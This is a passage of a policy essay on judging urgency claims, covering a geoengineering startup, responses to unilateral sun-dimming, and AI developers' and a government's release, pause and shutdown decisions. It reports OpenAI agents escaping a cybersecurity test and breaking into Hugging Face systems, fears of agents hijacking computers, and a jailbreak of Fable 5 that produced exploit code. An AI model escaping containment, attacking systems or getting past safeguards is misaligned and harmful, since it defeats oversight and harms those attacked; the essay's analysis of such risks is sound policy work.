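Stardust Solutions has not deployed anything, so its case tests whether outsiders can respond before deployment. In October 2025 the company announced a $60 million funding round, bringing its total to $75 million. It planned "outdoor contained experiments" as soon as April 2026, according to *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025). A modified aircraft would fly at about 18 km, suck in stratospheric air and mix it with the particles on board, so that almost nothing would escape.

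There is no public evidence that these tests took place. By February 2026 the chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, was ruling out outdoor testing for now, and SRM360's *Stardust*, an entry in a tracker of outdoor experiments, cites later reporting that the company has no current plans for any. According to the tracker, Stardust told investors in a 2023 pitch that it had already released "test particles" outdoors at low altitude. The public learned of this only when Politico reported it in 2025. Stardust calls the releases equipment checks, using materials such as the white smoke from air shows. They were probably harmless, but the company told investors about "experiments" while it tells the public that there were none.

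Yedvab claims that preparation is urgent. He told the *Independent* that governments may decide within a decade that they need the technology, and that "it would be irresponsible not to do the work now", according to Marcus in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*. Stardust says it would deploy only if governments decided to, and only for governments with adequate rules. It argues that its amorphous silica particles would avoid the ozone damage and acid rain that sulfur can cause. In April 2026 it published a voluntary code of conduct, and in May it released six papers on the particles and how to spread and track them. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir et al., 2026), co-written by Stardust co-founder Amyad Spector, adds that engineered particles could help build the measurement tools that any decision would need.

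Scientists gave the May papers mixed reviews in SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*. David Keith liked the work on coatings but thought the dispersal method was still a few orders of magnitude short of what deployment would need. He also saw no reason to think the particles were safer than sulfates, and expected them to carry more unknown risks. Stardust had measured the chemistry at room temperature. Ali Akherati, of the research group Reflective, pointed out that sulfuric acid already in the stratosphere would condense on the silica and give it much the same surface as the sulfate particles it is meant to replace.

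Other critics object to who is doing the work. Hiar (2026) reports in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* that Stardust had made scientists sign non-disclosure agreements before they could study its technology. In its 2023 pitch, the company envisaged full global deployment as soon as 2035 and revenue of about $1.5 billion a year, though it says this no longer reflects its thinking. It had also lobbied Congress for months before E&E News revealed it in *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months*. Yedvab replied that the company was asking for oversight, not funding. Shuchi Talati, who runs a non-profit that promotes fair deliberation on geoengineering, told Hiar that Stardust can't write its own safety standards and then certify that it meets them.

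Yedvab is right that governments would be worse off deciding in a crisis without good research. That is a reason to do the research early, but it doesn't justify doing it in secret or having it led by a company that profits only if someone deploys. The critics have had some effect, since Stardust has published details of its particles and dropped the April flights, although its need for government customers may have mattered more. Others in the field don't seem deterred. More than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

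### What worked in days and what took years

| Response | Fastest result | Slowest or weakest result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Official inquiries began a day after the first report on He | The iron had been in the sea for three months |
| Loss of funding or standing | He's university dismissed him within two months | Make Sunsets kept finding investors and customers |
| Orders to stop | China's science ministry took four days | The US has issued no known federal order against Make Sunsets |
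| Prosecution | He's sentence came after 13 months | No known charges over the iron |
| New law | Tennessee passed a ban 15 months after Mexico's announcement | Mexico's rules were still unfinished after three and a half years |
| Liability | None | No known payment to outsiders in any of the four cases |
| Diplomatic pressure | The dumping treaties' members objected to the iron within weeks | Their amendment has not taken effect |

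The fast responses came from people who already controlled something the actor needed. He Jiankui depended on a university and a ministry. In 2024, Alameda, California, stopped a University of Washington test that sprayed salt water from a retired aircraft carrier after only 20 minutes, although its mayor had first heard of the project in the news. None of these institutions had to wait for a new law on the technology. Publicity mattered because it reached people with that kind of control, and it had much less effect on a company whose customers already knew what they were buying.

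New statutes take longer and often miss the actor that prompted them. According to the University of Houston Law Center (2026), lawmakers in 38 US states have introduced 133 bills against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both since 2023, but only Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have enacted outright bans. Those bans don't apply in Nevada or California, and no state can keep out particles released across its border. The wording also leaves gaps. Tennessee prohibits releases made "with the express purpose" of affecting temperature, weather or sunlight, so a prosecutor has to prove that purpose. The Louisiana Legislature's *SB189* (2026), a separate law that took effect in August 2026, covers only chemicals released by burning fuel.

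Instead of a ban, the Houston report recommends permits that would prohibit unauthorised releases but still allow supervised research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* warns that bans would remove an option that might save lives. Permits can also help with lone actors, because applicants have to describe their plans before they act. But permits require officials who can judge an application, and a state without them might reasonably prefer a ban until it has some.

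Liability has had the least effect. Nobody could trace damage to a few hundred grams of sulfur dioxide, and a court would struggle to trace it even to a large programme, for the same reasons that a neighbour can't prove what caused a drought. A fund that the operator pays into beforehand avoids this problem, but an actor that deploys without consulting anyone probably won't pay into the fund either.

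### The dilemma of the second response

As a cooling programme grows, its releases become more clearly unlawful, but it also becomes harder to stop. Once it masks a full degree of warming, a safe exit takes about fifty years, so the states that object to it can either force a termination shock on everyone or put up with decades more of the cooling they opposed. This gives the government that started it bargaining power. Suppose a sudden end would cause its neighbours 100 units of harm and a gradual one 40. They would be better off conceding anything worth less than 60 units, in money, recognition or lifted sanctions, to get the gradual exit. In the first year, however, a sudden end might cause them only 2 units of harm and years of unwanted cooling 40, so they have no reason to concede anything.

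A threat to stop flying is not very believable, because the government would suffer from a termination shock too, and a hot country might suffer more than most. But the government can keep flying without threatening anything and leave the others to decide whether to cause the shock.

A second operator would weaken the first government's position. Because the particles last for months, other states with a fleet ready could take over before temperatures rose much, so the first government would no longer be the only one able to prevent the shock. But those states would have to build the kind of fleet they object to. Building it jointly and keeping it grounded under shared control would at least make it harder for one of them to use it alone.

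Sanctions also need to change as a programme grows. The penalties suggested for breaking a moratorium, such as withholding aircraft parts, fuel and airfields, are right for a small programme because they ground it. Above the 0.4°C threshold, grounding the aircraft would cause the shock. By then, other states should use penalties that leave the aircraft flying, such as freezing the assets of the officials responsible, restricting unrelated trade and excluding the government from decisions about how much to cool. They could lift these penalties in steps as the cooling falls, which gives the government a reason to follow the schedule. Medicine and equipment for the power grid should be exempt throughout, since the people in the heatwave did not choose the programme.

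In Parson and Reynolds's exercise, all eight teams tried to bring an unauthorised programme under shared control. That is probably the best available outcome for a large programme. But if other states take over the cost and keep the cooling at the level the first government set, that government gets what it wanted, and the next one thinking of acting alone will notice. States that take over a programme should lower the cooling target, bill the government that started it, and give that government no vote until the level of cooling has fallen.

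### A plan for the heatwave government's first flights

Suppose that the heatwave government sends up a handful of aircraft six months after its announcement, as it promised.

On the first day, its neighbours should find out what it has released. They can ask for the flight records and check them against aircraft tracking and their own samples of stratospheric air. They should publish the results, including what they don't yet know, because both governments will face rumours about every storm. They should rule out force and counter-geoengineering for now, since a few flights have not changed anyone's climate. Their most important calls are to Washington and Beijing. Erin Sikorsky, a former US intelligence official, told Hiar that the two "could stop somebody from doing this if they wanted to".

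During the first month, the neighbours should demand a pause while pausing is still harmless. The government would lose almost nothing by stopping, because flights on this scale can't relieve the heat. In return, the neighbours should offer emergency help with cooling centres and electricity, and a quick hearing of the case for a small authorised programme. If the government refuses, suppliers should cut off parts and fuel, and other countries should close their airfields to the fleet.

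The neighbours should also announce the size at which they will stop trying to ground the fleet and start trying to take it over. If a hundred aircraft provide one degree of cooling, about forty would reach the danger threshold, but model estimates vary so much that twenty would be a safer figure. If the government adds ten aircraft a year, the neighbours have about two years to try to ground the fleet.

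By the end of the first year, the programme should have stopped or be operating under agreed limits with outside monitors. If it is still growing, the neighbours should tighten the supply cut-off well before the fleet reaches twenty, because each month of growth makes the cut-off less usable. If a major power has joined and the fleet is already past that size, they should negotiate a joint operator and a timetable for reducing the cooling.

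They should also hold a public inquiry into who knew about the plan. Building even a few specialised aircraft takes years and hundreds of engineers, some of whom will have had doubts. Mello had doubts about He's experiment seven months before the public heard of it, and had no obvious place to report them. A confidential office that accepts such warnings would cost little and could give the neighbours years to bargain instead of six months.

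## Judge an AI developer that cites urgency

A government needs years to build a cooling fleet, so its neighbours have time to find out and object, but an AI developer can release a finished model within days. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model GPT-6 Astra had met the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. It began releasing the model to customers two days later.

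OpenAI is a frontier developer, a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Frontier developers tend to give the same few reasons for not waiting. They say rivals will build the same thing anyway, defenders need it before attackers get it, or the benefits are too great to delay.

### Rivals will build it anyway

According to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, three of OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that the number of actors building superintelligence was growing fast, and that stopping its development would take something like a global surveillance regime. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

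The factual part of this argument is easier to check than it was for the German bomb, which the Allies could only guess at. AI companies sell their models, so outsiders can compare them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. So another developer will probably match most new models within a year.

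A rival that would have released a similar model anyway would usually have done so later. If the gap is three months, releasing first gives attackers three extra months with the model and everyone else three fewer to prepare. The rival's speed also depends partly on the leader's. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to train their own models on and worse algorithms to steal.

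The claim that somebody will release a dangerous model anyway can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose each of a developer's three rivals has an independent 30% chance of releasing one. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so a developer who is certain that somebody will is wrong about a third of the time. But if all four companies release because each expects another to, they may get an outcome none of them wanted.

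Anthropic's new condition has a similar weakness. If every developer pauses only when it has a significant lead, nobody pauses in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. But a lone pause gains little time if a rival is close behind, and Anthropic does seem to have slowed down when it had a lead. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back a model, Mythos, from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The quotation comes from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter very critical of the company.

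The unilateralist's curse depends on how many developers could release something similar, and for Mythos that number may have been only one for some months in early 2026. A company with such a lead has fewer rivals' mistakes to worry about, but it can't also claim that somebody else is about to release the same thing.

### Defenders need it first

Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release to the public. In April 2026, the company instead gave it to selected defenders so they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Two months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cited the model as proof that AI had become a tool of national strategic importance.

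The urgency here is real, because the defenders' head start ends when a rival catches up. The value of the head start depends on how fast the defenders work. If they fix 10% of the remaining serious flaws each week, they will have fixed 34% after four weeks and 72% after twelve. This urgency is not a reason for a public release, which would let attackers and defenders start at the same time.

Restricting access is an imperfect safeguard. An unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic also decided who counted as a defender, so a hospital or power company outside the chosen group would have faced any leak without the tool that could find flaws in its own systems. A public body could choose more fairly, or at least publish its criteria.

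OpenAI made a similar case for Astra, saying it wanted such models to help defenders find flaws before attackers could exploit them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман предупреди за опасността AI да поеме контрола над бъдещето* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later argued that defenders need the most capable systems because malicious hackers are already getting hold of this kind of technology. If he is right, defenders are catching up rather than getting ahead, which is a good reason to equip them quickly but no reason to sell the same capability to everyone.

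OpenAI seems to have partly accepted this. The New Indian Express's *OpenAI to launch Astra with tougher safeguards after rogue agent incident* reported before the launch that access would be restricted at first. OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

### The benefits cannot wait

A release to ordinary customers therefore needs another justification, and developers usually cite the good that AI could do. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that the benefits of AI generally smarter than humans were so great that stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable. Amodei makes a more personal case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

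These are good arguments against stopping forever, but they are much weaker against a short delay. Suppose AI will lead to a treatment that saves a million lives a year, and a six-week delay in training makes the treatment arrive six weeks later. About 115,000 people would die who could have been saved, which is a serious loss. But if the delay also lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people by more than about 0.12 percentage points, it saves more lives on average than it loses. The main disagreement is over whether six weeks of safety work would lower the chance by that much.

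The figure of 115,000 is probably too high, because people would keep using existing models during the delay and a new model is only one step towards a treatment. Amodei writes that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, and that AI could overload the system. Shortening that process by one year would gain more than eight times as much as a six-week delay would lose.

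A company that uses this argument for a particular release should name the specific benefit of that release, rather than say that AI will cure diseases. In Astra's case, an official could have asked what the model would do for patients or scientists in September that its predecessor could not, and who would suffer if it were released in November instead.

### Whether the developer can take the model back

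A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer can host the model, keeping the weights on its own computers and letting customers send requests, or it can publish the weights so that anyone can download them and run the model in private.

| What the developer can do | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | Yes, as long as the safeguards work | Not reliably, because users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards |
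| Watch for misuse | Yes | No |
| Cut off one user | Yes, though the user may return under another name | No |
| Withdraw the model | Yes, within hours | No, because copies remain |
| Undo harm already done | No | No |

Mythos and Astra are hosted, so their release is easier to reverse than a large aerosol programme. That strengthens the case for releasing before all the evidence is in, but only if the company is willing to withdraw the model. A company has strong reasons not to withdraw a model if its customers could switch to a rival the same day.

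Even a company that withdraws a model can't recall everything. Attackers keep the flaws they have found, and competitors keep the answers they have used for distillation. Theft is worse because it makes a hosted model almost like a published one, and the copies are held by people willing to steal them.

Publishing a model's weights deserves a much stricter test, since one publisher can make a capability permanently available. Amodei told the US Senate in July 2023 that the growth of open models was going down "a very dangerous path". But publication also lets independent researchers study models more freely and makes it harder for a few companies to control the technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, counts such concentration of power as one of the two great dangers of AI, along with humanity losing control of its future, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically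 On Team Humanity*.

Fears about publication have also been wrong before. In 2019 OpenAI said its GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release in full, then published the full version later that year, and no disaster followed. Its caution delayed the release by only a few months. If the fear had been justified, nobody could have taken back a model published on the first day.

### Who judged the risk

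OpenAI wrote the threshold it applied to Astra. A model counts as Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets, given only a broad goal. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

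OpenAI deserves some credit for publicly giving its own product an alarming rating when a lower one would have been more convenient. The weakness is that it also decided which safeguards were good enough, and then earned the revenue from the release. Outsiders could test the model, but OpenAI did not need their permission to release it. In the terms used for emergency powers, it declared the danger, authorised the action and carried it out.

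Both companies have since agreed to admit embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic. Its report was unusually informative, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, according to Tech Trenches. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has delivered the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

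An evaluator who can inspect models but can't block them provides monitoring, not authorisation. Amodei now accepts that monitoring alone is insufficient. He wants government agencies or licensed testers to examine models, and a regulator to have the power to block dangerous ones.

### Whether safeguards speed up the race

Safeguards can create moral hazard if developers treat them as permission to go faster. OpenAI's framework comes close to this by design, since a model rated Critical can still be released with the safeguards that rating requires. In formal models of technology races, such as the one by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, competitors give up some safety for a better chance of winning.

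A simpler model shows how racing can cancel out a safeguard. Two developers choose speeds *x* and *y*, and the first wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). If it wins, its system causes a disaster with probability *kx*, where *k* is the risk each unit of speed adds. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and every other outcome is worth 0. The first developer therefore chooses the speed that maximizes *x*(1 − *kx*)/(*x* + *y*), which requires *y* = *kx*² + 2*kxy*. The second developer faces the same choice, so *x* = *y* and *kx* = 1/3.

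The chance of disaster is one in three whatever the value of *k*. If better safeguards halve the risk at any given speed, both developers double their speed and end up in as much danger as before. More competitors raise the risk, which is (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1) with *n* developers, or 43% with four.

Cancellation is complete only because speed adds risk but no expense for the developers. Real developers pay for chips and electricity. With a cost *c* for each unit of speed, the risk for two developers becomes 1/(3 + 4*c*/*k*). If *c* is half of *k*, the risk starts at 20%, and safeguards that halve *k* lower it to 14%. It would have fallen to 10% if nobody had sped up, so racing cancels about 43% of the improvement. A law that fixed the speed would preserve all of it, which is a good reason to combine safeguards with a speed limit.

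There is evidence that AI development has become faster, but not that safeguards are the reason. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI. An evaluator looking for moral hazard should check whether a company cites a new safeguard as its reason for shortening tests or approving a larger training run.

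### Acting alone to stop

A developer needs far less justification to pause than to release. Pausing exposes nobody to a new risk, and the developer can resume whenever it likes, so it doesn't need anyone's consent. This reasoning doesn't cover forcing other developers to stop, an issue that pivotal acts raise. Outsiders mainly need to know whether a voluntary pause is real, how much time it gains and what the company does with that time.

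In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). By the end of July more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, had signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics replied that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

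Pacing is less drastic than pausing. Daniel Eth, quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pausing to braking a car and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to it.

The companies then stopped some of their own work. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brockman said OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could work on security (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*). In September, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

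Anthropic slowed some of its own work in August. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step but the public needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Two months after its September pause, OpenAI released new versions of Astra and a second model, Sol (thezvi, *AI #196*).

### Amodei's two essays and OpenAI's answer

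In his essay of 12 September, Amodei explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone coherently and researchers would have learned little from studying them. By 2026, AI was speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown that a large group of agents could act together against targets nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He believed an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

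That forecast is also an emergency claim, and it comes from someone with a commercial interest and evidence that others can't see. But he used it to argue for going slower, which is easy to reverse if he is wrong, so it needs less proof than if he had used it to justify releasing a powerful model early.

His plan began with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic immediately committed to. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek a wider agreement including China. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed pacing within days. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

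On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and announced that Anthropic was acting alone. It had moved the pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. For 14 days after training each new model, it would not use that model for research into making later models more capable.

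Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model in this way. He still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build such models first.

Altman and Brockman published a statement a few hours later. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and said these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who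 would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The statement does not yet commit OpenAI to stopping at any particular point.

### How much time a lone pause buys

A pause by the leading developer delays the frontier only until another developer catches up. If the leader pauses for *d* weeks, and its nearest rival is *g* weeks behind and keeps working, the delay is the smaller of *d* and *g*. With a rival three weeks behind, a six-week pause delays the frontier by three weeks at most, and the former leader resumes three weeks behind.

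| Who pauses for six weeks | Nearest developer that carries on | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | Three weeks behind | Three weeks |
| The leader | Two months behind | Six weeks |
| A developer in second place | The leader | None |
| All US developers | A Chinese developer six months behind | Six weeks |

A rival that depends on copying the leader would take longer to catch up. If it works at three-quarters of its normal speed without new American models to learn from, it needs four weeks to do three weeks' work. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during its delay, so it will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

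A pause can be worthwhile even if it doesn't delay frontier development, because the company can use it to make its own next model safer. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It is also moving sensitive training onto isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws. If those measures prevent the theft of one dangerous model's weights, they may do more good than three weeks' delay. The potential for such safety gains is also the best argument against the February policy, which makes a pause depend on a lead over rivals.

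A developer can gain more time only if other developers stop as well. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a scheme in which evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, every participating developer pauses related work and resumes only after meeting set safety thresholds. The US lead over Chinese models may be less than six months, but even a three-month lead would outlast a six-week pause by all US developers. Fear of China is therefore a reason for US developers to limit the length of a joint pause, but a poor reason to refuse a six-week one.

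American companies may fear that competition law forbids such an agreement. Amodei thinks some forms of coordination will need government support. Altman said in September that companies didn't have to wait for an antitrust exemption or new law before starting to reassure the public. Both can be right, because a company can on its own publish its safety standards and admit evaluators, while an agreement among competitors to limit output carries much more legal risk.

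### The charge of self-interest

Critics suspect that these warnings are good for business. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to suit itself. Tech Trenches objects to the timing and substance of the November announcement. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November after raising about $81 billion. Its October prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month to a training run as a risk to investors, but the announcement presented the same delay as safety leadership.

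The newsletter also notes that Anthropic kept selling new models, including one released ten days after the September essay. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the November essay, which makes it hard to call the delay a sacrifice. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the announcement caused.

The proposed law could favour Anthropic as well. A company that has just raised $81 billion can more easily pay evaluators and wait 60 to 90 days than a smaller one trying to reach the frontier. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress became public. It would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. After criticism, Anthropic promised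 to revise the provision on state rules, and Amodei now says that states should be free to go further than federal law.

The companies reply that caution has cost them money. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and has argued for regulation despite accusations of hype and regulatory capture. OpenAI cites the cost of its September pause and its decision to publish commercially sensitive perplexity figures. It also argues that more careful companies would be at a disadvantage without shared standards, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

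UA.News reports a different defence from the economist Alex Tabarrok. He argues that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas companies and the public are debating AI rules openly. His argument is less convincing because the public learned of Anthropic's draft bill through a leak.

None of this settles whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a true warning. Outsiders can rarely prove a company's motives, so it is more useful to ask whether the company accepts limits that it can't lift by itself. Anthropic's delay doesn't pass that test yet, because the company set the original date and will decide when its safety work is good enough. Even so, Tech Trenches believes that some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

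Anthropic could remove most of the remaining doubt with little effort by giving the evaluators already in its offices the original schedule, the conditions for starting in January, and the computer logs that record when pretraining begins. The evaluators could also check which projects use each new model during its first 14 days, and publish what they find without asking the company's permission.

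## Judge a government that cites urgency over AI

Anthropic chose for itself when to delay its next model, but earlier in 2026 the US government had forced it to switch off two models already in use. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

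The government was stopping something, which usually needs less proof than releasing it. But a company that pauses its own work bears much of the loss itself, whereas this order fell on customers around the world who had no say. Outsiders should therefore test the government's claim of urgency like any other emergency claim.

### How the Fable 5 order came about

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong filters against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to selected defenders. According to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected.

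Two days after the launch, Amazon gave officials a report on a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Its researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had something to lose by reporting this. At least five other companies called officials, but their calls strengthen the case only if the companies had run their own tests.

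The two sides describe the next day differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The company source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

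David Sacks, the White House adviser who had earlier accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, gave the government's account on X. He wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Other officials called the order a last resort.

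In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all previously known, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. It argued that if governments recalled models for this, nobody could release a new one, because no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and grounded in technical facts.

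### A letter that needed no public consultation

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation a new regulation normally requires. Bloomberg published this one on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in listed countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. The department did not explain which military-intelligence use the models made possible.

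It is also doubtful whether using a hosted model counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, and the Commerce Department has traditionally not applied these rules to cloud services.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal authority was plausible, partly because some of the models' answers might count as controlled technology, but he wrote this the day before the letter became public. The Harvard essay was written with access to the text, and its more sceptical reading is better supported because the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. Rozenshtein himself notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests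 that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

### Testing the order

The model authorisation for an emergency cooling programme also works as a checklist for an emergency shutdown.

| Term | The Fable 5 order |
|---|---|
| Who declared | The executive branch, which also issued the order and decided when to lift it |
| Evidence | Amazon's report, which the government did not publish or attach to the letter |
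| Limits | Two named models, but every foreign national, including Anthropic's own staff |
| Expiry | None |
| Review | No hearing or appeal, though outsiders could sue |
| Paying for harm | Nothing for customers who lost the service |
| Winding down | Selected US organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the public regained Fable 5 on 1 July |

The evidence looked weaker as more of it came out. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, so the results need outside support. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts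 signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

A short shutdown can be reasonable even on weak evidence. Suppose switching off a model does its users 1 unit of harm a day, and leaving a grave jailbreak open would do 50. The shutdown is worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is grave exceeds 2%, so an official who puts that chance at 10% on Friday night should order it. Suppose tests then show that other models can do the same thing, a result that is ten times as likely if the jailbreak is minor as if it is grave. The chance falls to about 1.1%, and the shutdown is no longer worthwhile.

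The government may have known more than it published. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites Semafor's reporting that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish why they thought so. Anthropic says nobody raised this in its talks with the government. If officials believed it, they had good reason to tell the company, which keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. The model had been public for only three days, so Anthropic's staff could have searched its entire public history for signs of the group.

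It was also not clear that a worldwide shutdown was the only way to deal with the danger. The government could have asked Anthropic to block the reported technique and watch for anyone using it, or given it a few days to do so. Sacks says the company had its chance to fix the flaw, but 90 minutes, though long enough to withdraw a model, is hardly enough to train and test a new filter. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the model, and Rozenshtein warned that restricting staff access could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

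Review of the ban came from outside the process. On 18 June, four members of Congress sent Commerce twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models could do the same things, and who would decide on restoring access. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting, so secrecy was no reason to refuse. A company filed a lawsuit on 23 June. Under Ackerman's rules for emergency powers, the ban could not have lasted 18 days without legislators' approval.

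### The terms of return

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the Commerce Department, which had ordered the shutdown, tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported their view correctly, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide ban.

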